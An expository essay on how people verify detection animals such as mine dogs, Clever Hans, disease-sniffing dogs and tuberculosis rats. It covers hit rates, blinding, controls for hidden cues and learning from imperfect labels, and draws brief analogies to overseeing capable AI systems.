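# How people oversee animals that sense what they cannot, and what this implies for AI

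## The handler's problem: relying on a sense you do not have

People train detection animals to search for things that humans cannot readily sense, such as buried explosives, hidden drugs or the odour of a disease, and to signal when they find them. The handler works the animal and reports what it has found. Armies began using dogs in minefields during the Second World War, and by 2005 an estimated 1,000 dogs were searching for mines in twenty countries, according to *A Brief History of Mine Detection Dogs* (Evans, 2022).

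A mine dog typically marks a find by sitting or lying down beside it. If it crosses a strip of ground without doing either, someone has to decide whether to walk there. On 13 November 1997, a supervisor at a minefield in Maputo Province, Mozambique, walked onto such ground. The team had sent one of its dogs back to the kennels that morning with a tick bite in the eye. The other dog passed a ten-minute test, started searching at around 06:30 and worked, with two rests, until 09:00, when the team gave it another routine test. At 09:05 the supervisor entered the cleared area to finish a survey report, stepped on a mine and lost his left leg below the knee.

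Nobody established why the search had missed the mine. The accident record in DDAS (2004), a database of demining accidents, carries the note "dog missed mine (?)" and gives no result for the 09:00 test. The investigators suspected smoke residue from burning the undergrowth two weeks earlier, and they criticised the team's training. They judged from the crater that the mine had lain 40 to 45 cm down. The database's own analysis rejects that inference, because a mine on the surface of sandy soil also leaves a deep crater. The explosion showed exactly where the mine was, but not whether the dog had failed to smell it, had never put its nose over the spot, or had reacted in a way its handler did not recognise.

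Some mine-clearance authorities require handlers to be willing to walk over the ground their dogs have searched. Under the Lebanon Mine Action Center's *Guide for the use of Mine Detection Dogs (MDD)* (2023), a second dog searches the same ground and the handler must then be ready to walk over it; otherwise, the land does not count as searched. The demining specialist Andy Smith recalls in *Using animals as detectors* that handlers in many early programmes did not dare to do this. The rule gives handlers a very good reason to be careful, but it measures their confidence, and the Mozambican supervisor was presumably confident too. People who act on the output of an AI system that outperforms them at a task face a similar difficulty.

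### What the animals do better

How far a dog's sense of smell exceeds a person's is less settled than its reputation suggests. Reviews often repeat figures like the one in *Synthetic Cadaver Odorants and the Sulfur Gap* (2025), which reports that dogs detect odours at concentrations a thousand to a million times lower than people can. Hall, Johnston and colleagues (2021) are more careful in *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*. They note that researchers have measured the limits of dogs' sensitivity for only a handful of odorants, and that dogs are several-fold more sensitive than people to many of these, though people are sometimes more sensitive than dogs.

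The measurements also vary widely. Concha, Guest and colleagues (2019), in *Canine Olfactory Thresholds to Amyl Acetate in a Biomedical Detection Scenario*, trained ten dogs in the same way, with the same handler, to find one chemical diluted in mineral oil. The dogs' detection thresholds ranged from 40 parts per billion down to 1.5 parts per trillion, a more than 25,000-fold difference. The gap is even larger between two earlier experiments on acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, listed in a table in *Odor impact of volatiles emitted from marijuana, cocaine, heroin* (2015). Going by one experiment, dogs are about three billion times more sensitive to the acid than people; going by the other, they are about a thousand times less sensitive. Differences in method must account for much of that gap, since one experiment had dogs choose between odour ports for sugar and the other had them sit at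 a crucible on the floor. Whatever the cause, a handler cannot look up what a given dog will be able to smell.

The advantage is narrow as well. Most dogs have roughly 20/75 vision, according to Hall and colleagues, so they must come within 20 feet of something that a person with normal sight can make out at 75. On 3 June 1971 an American dog in Vietnam named Abby alerted to an artillery round on a trail, then passed a 35-pound anti-tank mine lying in a mud puddle. The soldier covering the team saw the mine. Further on, Abby correctly alerted to a buried 81 mm round and a hidden 500-pound bomb. (Evans quotes the case from a 1971 assessment of mine dogs' successes and failures.)

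Dogs do the widest range of this work. Troisi, Mills and colleagues, in *Behavioral and Cognitive Factors That Affect the Success of Scent Detection Dogs*, list searches for living people, corpses, drugs, firearms, explosives, endangered species and diseases. African giant pouched rats also use smell to search for explosives and to check sputum samples for tuberculosis. Experts disagree about how well the rats do in minefields. *Canine Olfaction* (2021) describes trained animals, including rats, as a very reliable way to find explosives, whereas Smith calls mine rats "a scam". Birds of prey have better eyesight than people. Falconers fly them at game and use them to drive other birds away from airfields.

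### How anyone learns whether the animal was right

A falconer can see at once whether the falcon has caught the grouse, even if the falconer's own eyes were too weak to spot the grouse beforehand.

A mine dog's handler finds out whether an alert was right only after people search the ground. Dogs are poor at pinpointing mines, partly because plant roots take up traces of explosive and release them some distance away, so the Lebanese guide requires people to search a whole area around each alert by hand. For a dog or rat that screens medical samples, the equivalent check is a laboratory test. These checks supply what researchers call ground truth, the best independent finding of whether a target was there. That finding can be wrong, for example when a deminer misses a small trace of explosive that a dog has correctly marked.

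Digging also checks a dog's alerts far more than its silences. Nobody excavates a whole field to confirm that the dog was right to keep walking, because the dog was brought to spare people that labour. The real test of ground declared clear therefore comes when people use it. Evans reports that in the Afghan province of Herat, one demining organisation counted seventeen accidents up to November 2010 after dogs had searched for anti-vehicle mines; sixteen people died. Smith, in *Is it safe to use free running search dogs?*, knows of at least 22 recorded accidents in which a dog missed a mine, and he regards that as an undercount. The database he draws on holds fewer than half of all investigated accidents, and it seldom includes missed mines that are found later without exploding. He adds that people mostly use dogs where they expect to find few mines, so a long run without accidents may be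 due more to the scarcity of mines than to the dogs' accuracy.

Some alerts are just as hard to check. If a drug dog alerts at a car and the police find nothing, the dog may have made a mistake, or it may have smelled a drug that was there yesterday. The search can't show which happened. *Canine detection for biodiversity protection* (2026) describes tests that avoided this problem because the researchers planted every target, and it acknowledges that unknown or residual odours could make false alerts harder to count in real operations. Much of the later argument over drug dogs' field records is about whether alerts like these were mistakes.

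### Counting hits, and what an alert is worth

The target is whatever the animal has learned to find. An alert is the trained signal by which it marks a target, though in practice an alert also depends on the handler. The glossary in *Crime Scene/Death Investigation* (2017), from the AAFS Standards Board, a US forensic standards body, defines an alert as a change in the dog's behaviour "as interpreted by the canine handler". An alert at a target is a hit, no alert at a target is a miss, and an alert where there is no target is a false alert.

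The hit rate is the share of targets that draw an alert. In a British trial in 1943, three dogs searched a kilometre of road and found nine of its ten mines, a hit rate of 90%. A soldier with a metal detector found four. In February 1945 a British dog platoon helped to clear a real minefield and found 112 of its 545 improvised mines and 100 of the other 333, about 24% overall (Evans gives both sets of figures). A hit rate describes a team's performance on a certain kind of target in certain conditions, and it can fall sharply when the targets or conditions change.

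The false alert rate is the share of target-free places or samples that a dog alerts to. It is easy to calculate for a row of boxes but has no clear meaning in an open field, because nobody can count the places the dog rightly ignored. In *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues (2020) suggest measuring false alerts relative to the number of distractors, which are non-target odours that the testers have planted. They note that the dog may never come across some of these.

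Neither rate tells an officer whether to open a particular bag. For that the officer needs the predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. *Range of detection and naturalistic search performance for spotted lanternfly (Lycorma delicatula)* (2026), a study of dogs that search for an insect pest's eggs, calls the same quantity precision and computes it as hits divided by hits plus false alerts. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of searched people, places or samples that contain a target. Writing p for prevalence, h for the hit rate and f for the false alert rate:

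predictive value = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a dog with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alert rate screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 (2%) carry a drug. It alerts to 18 of the carriers and 49 of the other 980 people. Only 18 of its 67 alerts, or about 27%, are correct, although the dog does well on both of the usual measures.

A more sensitive dog would barely help here. A perfect hit rate would raise the predictive value only to 29%, whereas cutting the false alert rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. Prevalence matters as much. If 20% of the people were carriers, 82% of the same dog's alerts would be correct. Tests often have about that prevalence (explosive in two of ten boxes is a standard arrangement), so a team can look far more trustworthy in a test than it will at an airport.

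A dog's silence is also informative. In the worked example, the dog passes over 933 people, and two of them, about 0.2%, are carriers. Its silence cuts the chance that a given person is carrying a drug by a factor of about nine. That is probably enough for a drug search, but it may not be enough for someone about to step onto a minefield.

### Three sources of error

A wrong result can occur because the animal did not detect the target, because somebody prompted the animal, or because the handler misread the animal. These causes often look the same to an observer, and fixing one may not help with the others.

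It takes deliberate effort to tell a dog's misses from its handler's errors. Two experimenters reviewed video of every field test for *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings* (2023), which concerns a fatal disease of deer. They scored a miss against the dog if it sniffed the infected sample and gave no trained response, and a handler error if the handler had never brought the dog to the sample. They recorded the handler's calls separately.

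Dogs miss targets for several reasons. Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, hid the explosives C4 and TNT in taped cardboard boxes, and thirteen certified teams found only 7 of 26 targets. When the same explosives were put in boxes with holes drilled in the lids, every team found the C4, but only two found the TNT. Most of the dogs apparently did not recognise TNT. They did recognise C4, so they must have missed it earlier because of the sealed parcel or the way they searched it. They tended to skim the top, while odour leaks out at the seams and corners. After less than half an hour of training per dog, the teams found 16 of 26 targets. Their false alerts also increased, and because there was no control group, it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice with the test itself.

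Prompting, or cueing, is usually unintentional. Handlers linger where they expect a target and hurry past places they think are empty, and dogs are very good at picking up such signs. The usual defence is to keep people from knowing where the targets are. In a single-blind test the handler does not know but an evaluator does, so the evaluator can still reveal the answer to the dog or handler. In a double-blind test nobody present knows. NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment*, an entry in a US government lexicon of forensic terms, defines the test as one in which they also do not know whether there is any target at all. Lazarowski and colleagues regard the double-blind test as the only one that truly reflects real work, where nobody knows the answer either.

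Misreading is the hardest of the three to see in the figures. Dogs half-sit, or pause and move on, and experienced handlers often call a find from a change in the dog's behaviour before any trained signal. They can also overrule a dog that was right. How much of this the figures show depends on what the scorer records. NIST's *False Alert* defines the term as a trained response by the dog with no target odour present. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (2020) instead scored hits and false alerts by what the handler called, and Bunker and colleagues likewise recorded an alert only if the handler declared a target. Under that rule, if a dog sits correctly at a bomb and its handler says nothing, the scorer records that the dog missed it.

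## Finding out what the animal is responding to

A dog can choose the right box every time without looking for the target, because the trainer rewards the choice and the dog can learn to rely on anything that sets that box apart. That might be the explosive inside, the scent left by the glove of the person who put it there, or the trainer's habit of going quiet as the dog gets close. As long as these occur together, a dog that has learned any one of them earns the same score. Lazarowski and colleagues mention dogs that trained on very small amounts of an explosive and turned out to be detecting plasticiser residue from the pipettes staff had used to prepare the samples.

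A trainer who could smell the explosive might have noticed what the dog was responding to. Because trainers can't smell it, they have to change one feature of the task at a time and see whether the dog's choices change. This method predates mine dogs by several decades, and its best-known subject was a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a Berlin horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic, spell, name musical notes and know the calendar, answering mostly by tapping a forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed in these abilities, and several other people could get correct answers from the horse too. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes asking the same kinds of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. Hans tapped out the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody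 did. To test addition, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 when they repeated them with the answers known.

The procedure was easy to spoil. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and the horse's keeper, who had been standing nearby, turned out to know those four answers.

These tests showed that Hans could not add, but they did not show what he was doing instead. Von Osten thought the horse could hear questions that people only spoke inwardly, and he had evidence from his own tests. When he blocked the supposed sound, for example with ear-muffs, 19 of 20 answers were wrong; when he left a path for it, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers with the horse's ears covered, and also without asking the question at all, even in his head, so von Osten had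 apparently been producing the results he expected.

Pfungst next tested whether Hans relied on sight. He fitted the horse with large blinkers and sorted the tests by whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in only two of the 35 in which he could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinkers had been misleading because Hans strained to look round them, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten had counted them as tests without sight, which made it look as if Hans did not need to see anyone.

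Distance gave the same answer. Hans performed accurately with the questioner up to three and a half metres away, got about a third right between four and four and a half metres, and failed completely beyond that. (Von Osten asked most of these questions himself, under the impression that Pfungst was testing the horse's hearing.)

Pfungst eventually found the signal by watching von Osten. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst made the same movements when he asked the questions, and his colleagues described them as often imperceptible. Observers with stopwatches confirmed that the jerk came before the horse stopped for Pfungst and one other questioner, but von Osten's movements were so slight that his timings were much less clear.

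Pfungst identified the movements Hans was responding to by making them on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and got 20 taps. When questioners deliberately suppressed the movements, the horse failed. Earlier tests in which the questioner did not know the answer had ruled out arithmetic, but they had not identified the cue. Researchers who study smell can rarely run this kind of test, because they cannot easily produce the odour they suspect on its own.

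### What the mine dogs were finding

The British army assumed that mine dogs found mines by smell. After the Second World War, a veterinary officer, Major R. Cawthorne, tried to confirm this. *In Dogs We Trust?* (Kirk, 2013), a history of the research, describes how he had the olfactory nerves of four trained dogs severed and put two others through the same surgery without cutting the nerves. The four dogs became only slightly worse at finding mines. They ignored substances whose smell should have distressed them, which suggested that the operation had worked, but they reacted normally to a bitch in season, which suggested that they could still smell. Cawthorne's work ended in 1947 without establishing whether the dogs relied on smell to find mines.

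The War Office then recruited Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist at the University of Birmingham, whose assistants ran experiments from 1951 to 1956. Zuckerman insisted that it was an open question whether dogs could find mines at all. To remove the clues that digging leaves, his team put objects in a row of four wells instead of burying them. Each well was lined with breezeblock and covered with a metal grid and hessian cloth. The dogs found wooden and metal cubes, glass dishes and mines in the wells. They did worse with smaller objects, so Zuckerman inferred that the dogs were detecting a chemical, probably by smell.

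The next two experiments did not fit that theory well. In the first, the team contaminated the wells with strong odours such as aniseed, expecting them to mask the hidden object's odour. No odour had a consistent effect. An odour might hinder one dog but not another, and the same dog reacted differently at different times. In the second, the team hid lumps of breezeblock in the breezeblock wells. The dogs should have had nothing distinctive to smell, but all of them were good at finding the lumps.

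Masking odours are the weaker of these objections, since a dog that can pick one odour out of a mixture need not be put off by an added one. The breezeblock result was harder to explain. Zuckerman's team kept the smell theory and blamed the apparatus, suggesting that the dogs could hear a difference in resonance between full and empty wells. A new assistant, David Moulton, made careful recordings and found little if any difference. By then, however, the team had found that dogs in a roofed tunnel with electric fans did better when the air flowed towards a well and worse when it flowed away. This convinced Zuckerman that the dogs were responding to something in the air. Kirk writes that the breezeblock results "were quietly forgotten".

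The fan experiment is reasonable evidence that the dogs used smell, but it does not show that they smelled the mine. A lump of breezeblock that someone has stored, carried and set down may well smell different from the wall around it, if only because people have touched it. If so, the dogs could have used smell in all these experiments but responded to scents the objects picked up from handling. Moulton later introduced strict decontamination of objects and wells. When scientists at a symposium in 1969 asked how the breezeblock result fitted with smell, the team members replied that they had never had enough information "to give a real answer".

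The team was also selective about which dogs to believe. If the dogs were smelling mines, deeper burial should have made the task harder. Tests in 1953 and 1954 used three dogs, and each dog's pattern of results stayed the same across repeated tests. Only Duke did worse with depth, as the theory predicted. Frank did equally well at every depth, and Slam improved. The team called Duke "reliable" and "attentive", but described Frank and Slam as nonchalant and treated them as anomalies.

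In open-field tests, the team laid mines in one field in the standard way and also made dummy sites, where they disturbed the soil but buried nothing. On a second field they stripped off all the topsoil, laid the mines, then replaced and smoothed the soil so that every spot looked the same. The dogs did worse on the first field than they had with the wells, and they were of no practical value on the second. Further tests with mines of different ages suggested that the dogs were reacting mainly to recently disturbed soil. In 1956 Zuckerman concluded that dogs were of no practical use for finding mines.

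That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which applies to dogs that the team had trained in wells and tunnels and then repeatedly retrained for new tasks. But others came to suspect the same cues. Evans cites a 1974 study which proposed that mine dogs respond to human scent and disturbed earth as well as to the mine, and that this was why dogs in tests missed few mines but gave frequent false alerts. These cues may also partly explain why British dogs did much better in the road trial of 1943 than in the real minefield of 1945. The testers had laid the trial mines only 24 hours earlier. Disturbed soil is a good guide to a recently buried mine but becomes a worse one as the ground settles, and the dog's handler has no way of noticing the change.

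### Dogs that memorised their samples

Trainers of medical detection dogs have few samples, and each comes from a particular person. *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection* (Elliker, Sommerville and colleagues, 2014) describes a prostate cancer study that used urine from 50 men with the disease and 67 without it. The study began with ten dogs. In the later stage of training, a dog sniffed an array of holes with urine from a cancer patient under one and control samples under the others. The trainer, who did not know which sample was which, named the dog's choice aloud, and an investigator out of sight said whether it was right.

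Only two dogs learned the task. In the last 30 runs before testing began, a Labrador chose the cancer sample 80% of the time and a Border collie 50%. Guessing among the four holes would give 25%. The researchers were convinced that the Labrador had learned the odour of prostate cancer. They then tested both dogs under double-blind conditions with urine from men whose samples the dogs had never smelled. The Labrador was right in 2 of 15 runs, and in 2 of 16 in a second test after about eight more months of training. The collie was right in 4 of 16, the rate expected from guessing.

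The most likely explanation, according to Elliker and colleagues, is that the dogs had memorised individual men. New samples arrived in small batches, so the trainers had to reuse old ones. The Labrador's last 30 training runs used cancer samples from only 12 donors, and earlier research had found that dogs can remember at least ten odours. The researchers had expected to have too many samples for the dogs to remember.

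The researchers also considered whether the first test had confused the Labrador, because the handler rewarded every choice, right or wrong. In the second test, a referee on speakerphone immediately told the handler whether each choice was correct, so the dog earned rewards only for choosing cancer samples, but it did no better. Memorisation therefore fits the results better than a loss of motivation or a change of strategy.

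Memorisation could partly explain an earlier result that had seemed to rule it out. During training, the Labrador picked the cancer sample in six of eight runs with samples from new donors. But only 11 of the control samples that day were new, and eight runs needed at least 16, even with the smallest arrays the team used. The dog must have smelled some of the controls before, that day or earlier, so it may sometimes have picked the cancer sample because it was unfamiliar.

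Good training scores had misled others as well. *Innovative Diagnostic Methods for Early Prostate Cancer Detection through Urine Analysis*, a review, describes a trial that Gordon and colleagues published in 2008. Four dogs had progressed from telling cancer samples from empty tubes to picking out one cancer sample among six controls. In 33 blind runs, they identified the cancer sample about 20% of the time.

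Prostate cancer may still have an odour despite these failures. In *Feasibility of integrating canine olfaction with chemical and microbial profiling of urine*, two extensively trained British dogs worked on samples from Johns Hopkins University in the United States. Their trainers first recalibrated them on 5 cancer and 15 control samples from the new source. In a double-blind trial with further samples, each dog then found 5 of 7 cancers, with false alert rates of 24% and 30%. That is better than guessing, but seven cancers is a very small sample. The trial also does not show how the dogs would have done on the American samples without recalibration.

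The obvious remedy for memorisation is more samples. Lazarowski and colleagues explain that a large and varied training set makes individual samples harder to remember, so learning what they have in common becomes the easier strategy. Elliker's team doubted they could find a larger pool of donors. They suggested always presenting cancer samples alongside control samples, even at the beginning of training. Their own dogs had started by learning to respond to cancer urine among empty tubes.

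### A new variant at Helsinki airport

Dogs that pass a test with new people can still fail when the target changes. Trainers in Finland taught dogs to recognise COVID-19 from skin swabs when only the original, or wild-type, virus was circulating. Four of the dogs then took part in a trial at Helsinki-Vantaa airport with swabs from 420 people, 114 of them infected. None of the dogs had smelled the samples before, and the people running the sessions did not know which were positive. The dogs' overall hit rate was 92%, and their false alert rate was 9%. In the first two batches, collected before any new variant emerged, the hit rate was 99%.

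Later batches included the alpha variant. The four dogs unanimously marked 89% of the confirmed wild-type samples, but only 36% of the alpha samples. A sample counted as missed if even one dog passed it over, so individual dogs will have done better than this on alpha. In a separate part of the study, the dogs screened 303 arriving passengers and missed the only one who tested positive, who had the alpha variant.

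Medical Xpress (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that the result "proves the scent dogs' robust discriminatory power". They recommended training on every relevant variant and thought that dogs could learn a new one within a few hours. The result also shows that the dogs had learned a narrower target than their trainers wanted. The trainers had meant to teach them to detect any COVID-19 infection, but every example of infection came from one variant, so the training scores could not have revealed the difference. Fast retraining is useful only if people know that the virus has changed, which they learned here from laboratory tests.

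The dogs' failure on the alpha samples makes their earlier success more credible. The team had kept positive and negative samples in separate boxes and prepared them on separate tables, so the dogs might have learned the smell of a box or a table. If they had relied on those smells, they should have found alpha as easily as the wild type, because the alpha samples were positives too. This isn't conclusive, because the alpha samples were also among the last the team collected, and their age or storage time may have made a difference.

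### Four controls and what each leaves open

The simplest control is to present samples from new sources, such as different patients, another explosives manufacturer or a different preparer. If the dog still alerts, it has not merely memorised the old samples, and it is not relying on contamination that built up in them through use. It could still be responding to anything the old and new targets share, or to novelty, because a dog drawn to unfamiliar odours will pick out a new target among familiar controls. Lazarowski and colleagues therefore recommend including distractors that are also new to the dog.

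Matched blanks help rule out the possibility that an animal is responding to background smells instead of the target. For explosives, a matched blank is a clean, empty container like the one that holds the target. For a disease, it is a sample from someone who resembles the patient in age, sex and circumstances but does not have the disease. Grandjean, Sarkis and colleagues (2020), in *Can the detection dog alert on COVID-19 positive persons*, used both kinds in an early trial in Paris and Beirut, in which six dogs picked out the positive sample in 76% to 100% of runs. Some of the cones that the dogs sniffed held only the gauze or tube used to collect sweat. To rule out the smell of a hospital, the researchers matched each positive sample with a negative one from the same hospital. But all the infected people had symptoms, and none of the uninfected people, some of whom were nurses, did.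 The dogs could therefore have been responding to fever or to illness in general.

Even imperfectly matched controls can sometimes rule out an explanation. In *Highly sensitive scent-detection of COVID-19 patients in vivo by trained dogs*, dogs sniffed 848 people directly and had a hit rate of 96% and a false alert rate of 5%. About 81 of the 92 infected people were hospital patients, while most of the uninfected were hospital staff or government employees. But the dogs can't have been alerting to the smell of hospital patients in general, because the uninfected included some 188 hospital patients. A 5% false alert rate means about 37 false alerts, so even if all of them fell on these patients, the dogs would have alerted to only a fifth of the group. The dogs could still have been responding to something else that infected patients had in common, such as their symptoms.

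Blanks are of limited use if people treat them differently from targets, so the third control is a set of distractors handled by the same people, with the same gloves, packaging and storage as the targets. Grandjean and colleagues used the same brand of gloves for everyone at a given hospital, but staff wore two pairs and full protective clothing when they sampled infected people, and one pair for the others. Positive and negative samples travelled in separate coolers. These precautions made sense for infection control, but they meant that every positive sample had been handled in a way that no negative sample had. The team also used some samples in two or three trials with the same dog, so the dog could have remembered them.

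Dogs trained to find a scent can also respond to other odours that accompany it. Aviles-Rosa, Medrano and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an automated human scent olfactometer*, trained two dogs to recognise human scent by pumping air from a box with a person inside to one of three ports in another room. The researchers then sent odours from the person's own deodorant, shampoo and similar products to the other ports. In the first two sessions with these odours, 70% of the dogs' false alerts were to the products. The dogs got no reward for these alerts and soon stopped making them.

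Distractors of this kind test for cues the researchers have thought of. The fourth control, removing the target and leaving everything else unchanged, also tests for some they have not. After nine sessions with the distractors, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues took the person out of the box and ran a session as usual, with the same valves opening in the same way. If the dogs had been relying on the click of a valve, a change in air pressure or the smell of the box, they would have kept alerting to the port connected to the box. They never alerted to that port in 16 trials. In a second such test, after more training, they alerted to it in one of 16 trials.

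Pfungst's tests without knowledge worked on the same principle, as did Zuckerman's dummy sites, where the soil was disturbed but there was no mine. This control is rarely possible with medical samples, because nobody can remove the cancer from a urine sample. A surgeon can remove it from a patient, however, and Elliker and colleagues relay an anecdote about a dog that took a renewed interest in a woman some months after an operation for breast cancer. Doctors found that the tumour had come back in the scar, and the dog lost interest again after she was treated. This is a single anecdote and nobody was blinded, but it compares the dog's responses to the same person with and without a tumour, which is the right comparison.

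Removing the target shows that the dog needs something that comes with it, but not which part. A person in a box also adds warmth and moisture to the air, which is one reason Aviles-Rosa's team dried the air before it reached the ports. The team then trained six other dogs to alert to the air around a whole person and tested them on parts of that scent, without rewards that might have taught them which parts to alert to. The dogs alerted to less than 10% of the objects that had been in contact with a person, such as worn clothing and gauze held under the arm. In a later experiment, they alerted to breath alone 88% of the time, but only 50% of the time when the person sat in the box and breathed out through a snorkel that carried the breath away.

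The exact share is uncertain because the later experiment used only two volunteers and the figure for breath was much lower in the first experiment, at a little over 40%. But the dogs had passed the earlier controls, and what their trainers called human scent was largely breath to them. They mostly ignored worn clothing, which might seem a sensible substitute for a hidden person in training.

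## Rewarding an animal when nobody knows the right answer

Like the handler who rewarded the prostate cancer dogs for every choice, working handlers often cannot tell whether an alert is right. If a handler immediately rewards a dog for alerting at a suitcase that turns out to be clean, the dog may give more false alerts. Waiting until someone has opened the suitcase doesn't help much, because a dog connects a reward with whatever it did just before. But if the handler never rewards alerts at work, the dog learns that alerts earn rewards only in training.

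A dog can gradually search less even if its alerts stay accurate. *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I* (Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues, 2023) describes detection as a chain of two behaviours, searching and then alerting. Finding the target odour rewards the search and prompts the alert, and food or a toy then rewards the alert. Where there are no targets, nothing rewards the search.

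One solution is to mix in samples whose status the organisers already know, and to reward the animal only for those. A programme in Tanzania has done this for years with rats that sniff for tuberculosis.

### Seven known positives in every seventy samples

APOPO, a Belgian nonprofit based in Morogoro that also trains rats to find landmines, has used giant African pouched rats to check human sputum for tuberculosis since 2007. The rats mostly re-examine samples that clinics have found negative. The clinics traditionally use smear microscopy, in which a technician stains a smear of sputum and looks for bacteria that show up as bright red rods. Technicians seldom report tuberculosis where there is none, but they miss many cases. Poling, Mahoney and colleagues (2015), in *Using giant african pouched rats to detect human tuberculosis*, put the share of cases the technique detects at anywhere from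 about 20% to 80%.

*Pouched Rats' Detection of Tuberculosis in Human Sputum* (Mahoney, Weetjens and colleagues, 2012) describes a typical session. Staff heat the sputum to kill the bacteria, then place pots of it under ten small holes in the floor of a clear plastic cage about two metres long. The rat walks along the row while an experimenter slides open each hole in turn. The rat alerts by holding its nose over a hole for five seconds, which APOPO has since cut to three. Handlers need less judgement to recognise a timed pause than a dog's half-sit.

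Each session had 70 samples, of which the clinics had found 63 negative and seven positive. When a rat paused, the experimenter told a colleague, who looked up the clinic's result. If it was positive, the experimenter sounded a click and gave the rat mashed banana and ground pellets through a syringe. If it was negative, the experimenter closed the hole and the rat moved on without food. The team treated the negative samples as unknown, so it did not yet count an alert at one of them as right or wrong.

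Under this system, rats earn food only for verified alerts, but every rat can earn food in every session, in the same cage and for the same behaviour. However, a rat gets nothing for finding a case the clinic missed. Later laboratory tests found tuberculosis in 43 of the study's 814 clinic-negative samples, so a typical session had about three hidden cases besides the seven known ones, and a rat that found all ten would have been fed for only seven. Animals will keep up a behaviour that is rewarded only some of the time, provided they can't tell when the reward will come. If the rats could smell a difference between the known cases and the hidden ones, they would learn to skip the hidden ones, which are the cases APOPO wants them to find.

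### Learning from a test that misses cases

The rats' training uses the clinics' results too. A rat gets food for pausing at samples that technicians found positive and none for pausing at the others, and yet it goes on to find cases that technicians missed. This is possible because the labels are wrong in a fairly harmless way. Most of the positive ones are right: 86 of the 96 clinic-positive samples in the study by Mahoney and colleagues did contain tuberculosis. They are enough to teach the rat an odour. The negative labels are wrong about 5% of the time, often because the sample held too few bacteria for the technician to come across any. If such a sample still smells of tuberculosis, the rat can apply what it learned from the stronger ones. (People who train a strong AI model on a weaker supervisor's labels are hoping for something similar.)

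Labeling errors are a problem when they correlate with something the rat can smell. The best-documented example is the concentration of bacteria in a sample. Technicians find heavily infected samples most easily, so these make up most of the training set. Poling and colleagues describe an experiment in which five rats trained on whatever positive samples the clinics sent, and five others trained only on positive samples with few bacteria. When tested on low-bacteria samples, the first group found 55% of them and the second found 82.8%, with similar false alert rates of 14.4% and 17.5%. The clinics supplied too few of these samples for APOPO to adopt the second kind of training at the time, though it had apparently done so by late 2015.

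Rats can also learn from a technician's false positives. Agizew, Soka and colleagues (2025), in *The incremental value of tuberculosis detecting African giant pouched rats*, note that smear microscopy may not distinguish tuberculosis from other mycobacteria, or from *Rhodococcus* and *Nocardia*, which are also rod-shaped and take up the stain. Whenever a technician makes that mistake, the rats earn food for responding to the wrong odour. In one experiment that Poling and colleagues review, rats alerted to two of three samples containing *Rhodococcus* and two of three containing *Nocardia*. Six samples are only weak evidence that the rats had learned the wrong odours, and rats in a follow-up experiment ignored both bacteria when researchers added pure cultures of them to clean sputum.

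An animal can learn the wrong thing even from correct labels, as some of the dogs in the previous section did. Mwampashi, Cutright and colleagues (2023), in *Scent detection of Brucella abortus by African giant pouched rats (Cricetomys ansorgei)*, trained nine rats to find *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people. The rats detected 94% of the positive samples and falsely alerted to about 2% of the others. The researchers then added samples of plain blood agar, the medium on which they had grown the *Brucella*. The rats alerted to 31% of these in the first session and 53% in the second. Perhaps they had learned the medium's smell as part of the target, although they may also have been drawn to an unfamiliar smell.

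### How many rats must agree

A rat gets through samples quickly, so APOPO can have several rats sniff each one. Someone then has to decide how many rats must alert before the sample counts as positive. Mahoney and colleagues had ten rats sniff all 910 samples and calculated the results for every possible threshold. Their ground truth came from culture, in which technicians try to grow the bacteria for up to eight weeks, followed by PCR, which identifies the bacteria from their DNA. These tests found tuberculosis in 129 samples, and the last column below is calculated from that number.

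| Rats that must alert | Hit rate | False alert rate | Share of flagged samples with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 84.5% | 36.0% | 28% |
| 2 of 10 | 81.4% | 24.3% | 36% |
| 4 of 10 | 74.4% | 13.4% | 48% |
| 7 of 10 | 65.1% | 6.7% | 62% |
| 10 of 10 | 53.5% | 1.9% | 82% |

Requiring a second rat to alert loses four infected samples but removes about 90 false alerts. Going from seven rats to ten loses 15 infected samples and removes only 37 false alerts. No threshold makes the rats a good replacement for the technicians. When six rats were required, they had the same hit rate as the clinics' microscopy, 66.7%, but a false alert rate of 8.1%, compared with the clinics' 1.3%. The rats are useful because they find some infections that the clinics miss.

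Agreement among the ten rats is also much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges would be, because the rats tend to make the same mistakes. The average rat alerted to 12.7% of the samples without tuberculosis. If the rats had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have alerted to about 74% of those samples, and all ten would almost never have alerted to the same one. Instead, at least one rat alerted to 36%, and all ten alerted to the same 15 or so. All ten also missed the same 20 of the 129 infected samples. If their misses had been independent, we would expect there to be no infected sample that all ten missed. This overlap isn't surprising, since the rats learned from the same kind of samples and the same labels.

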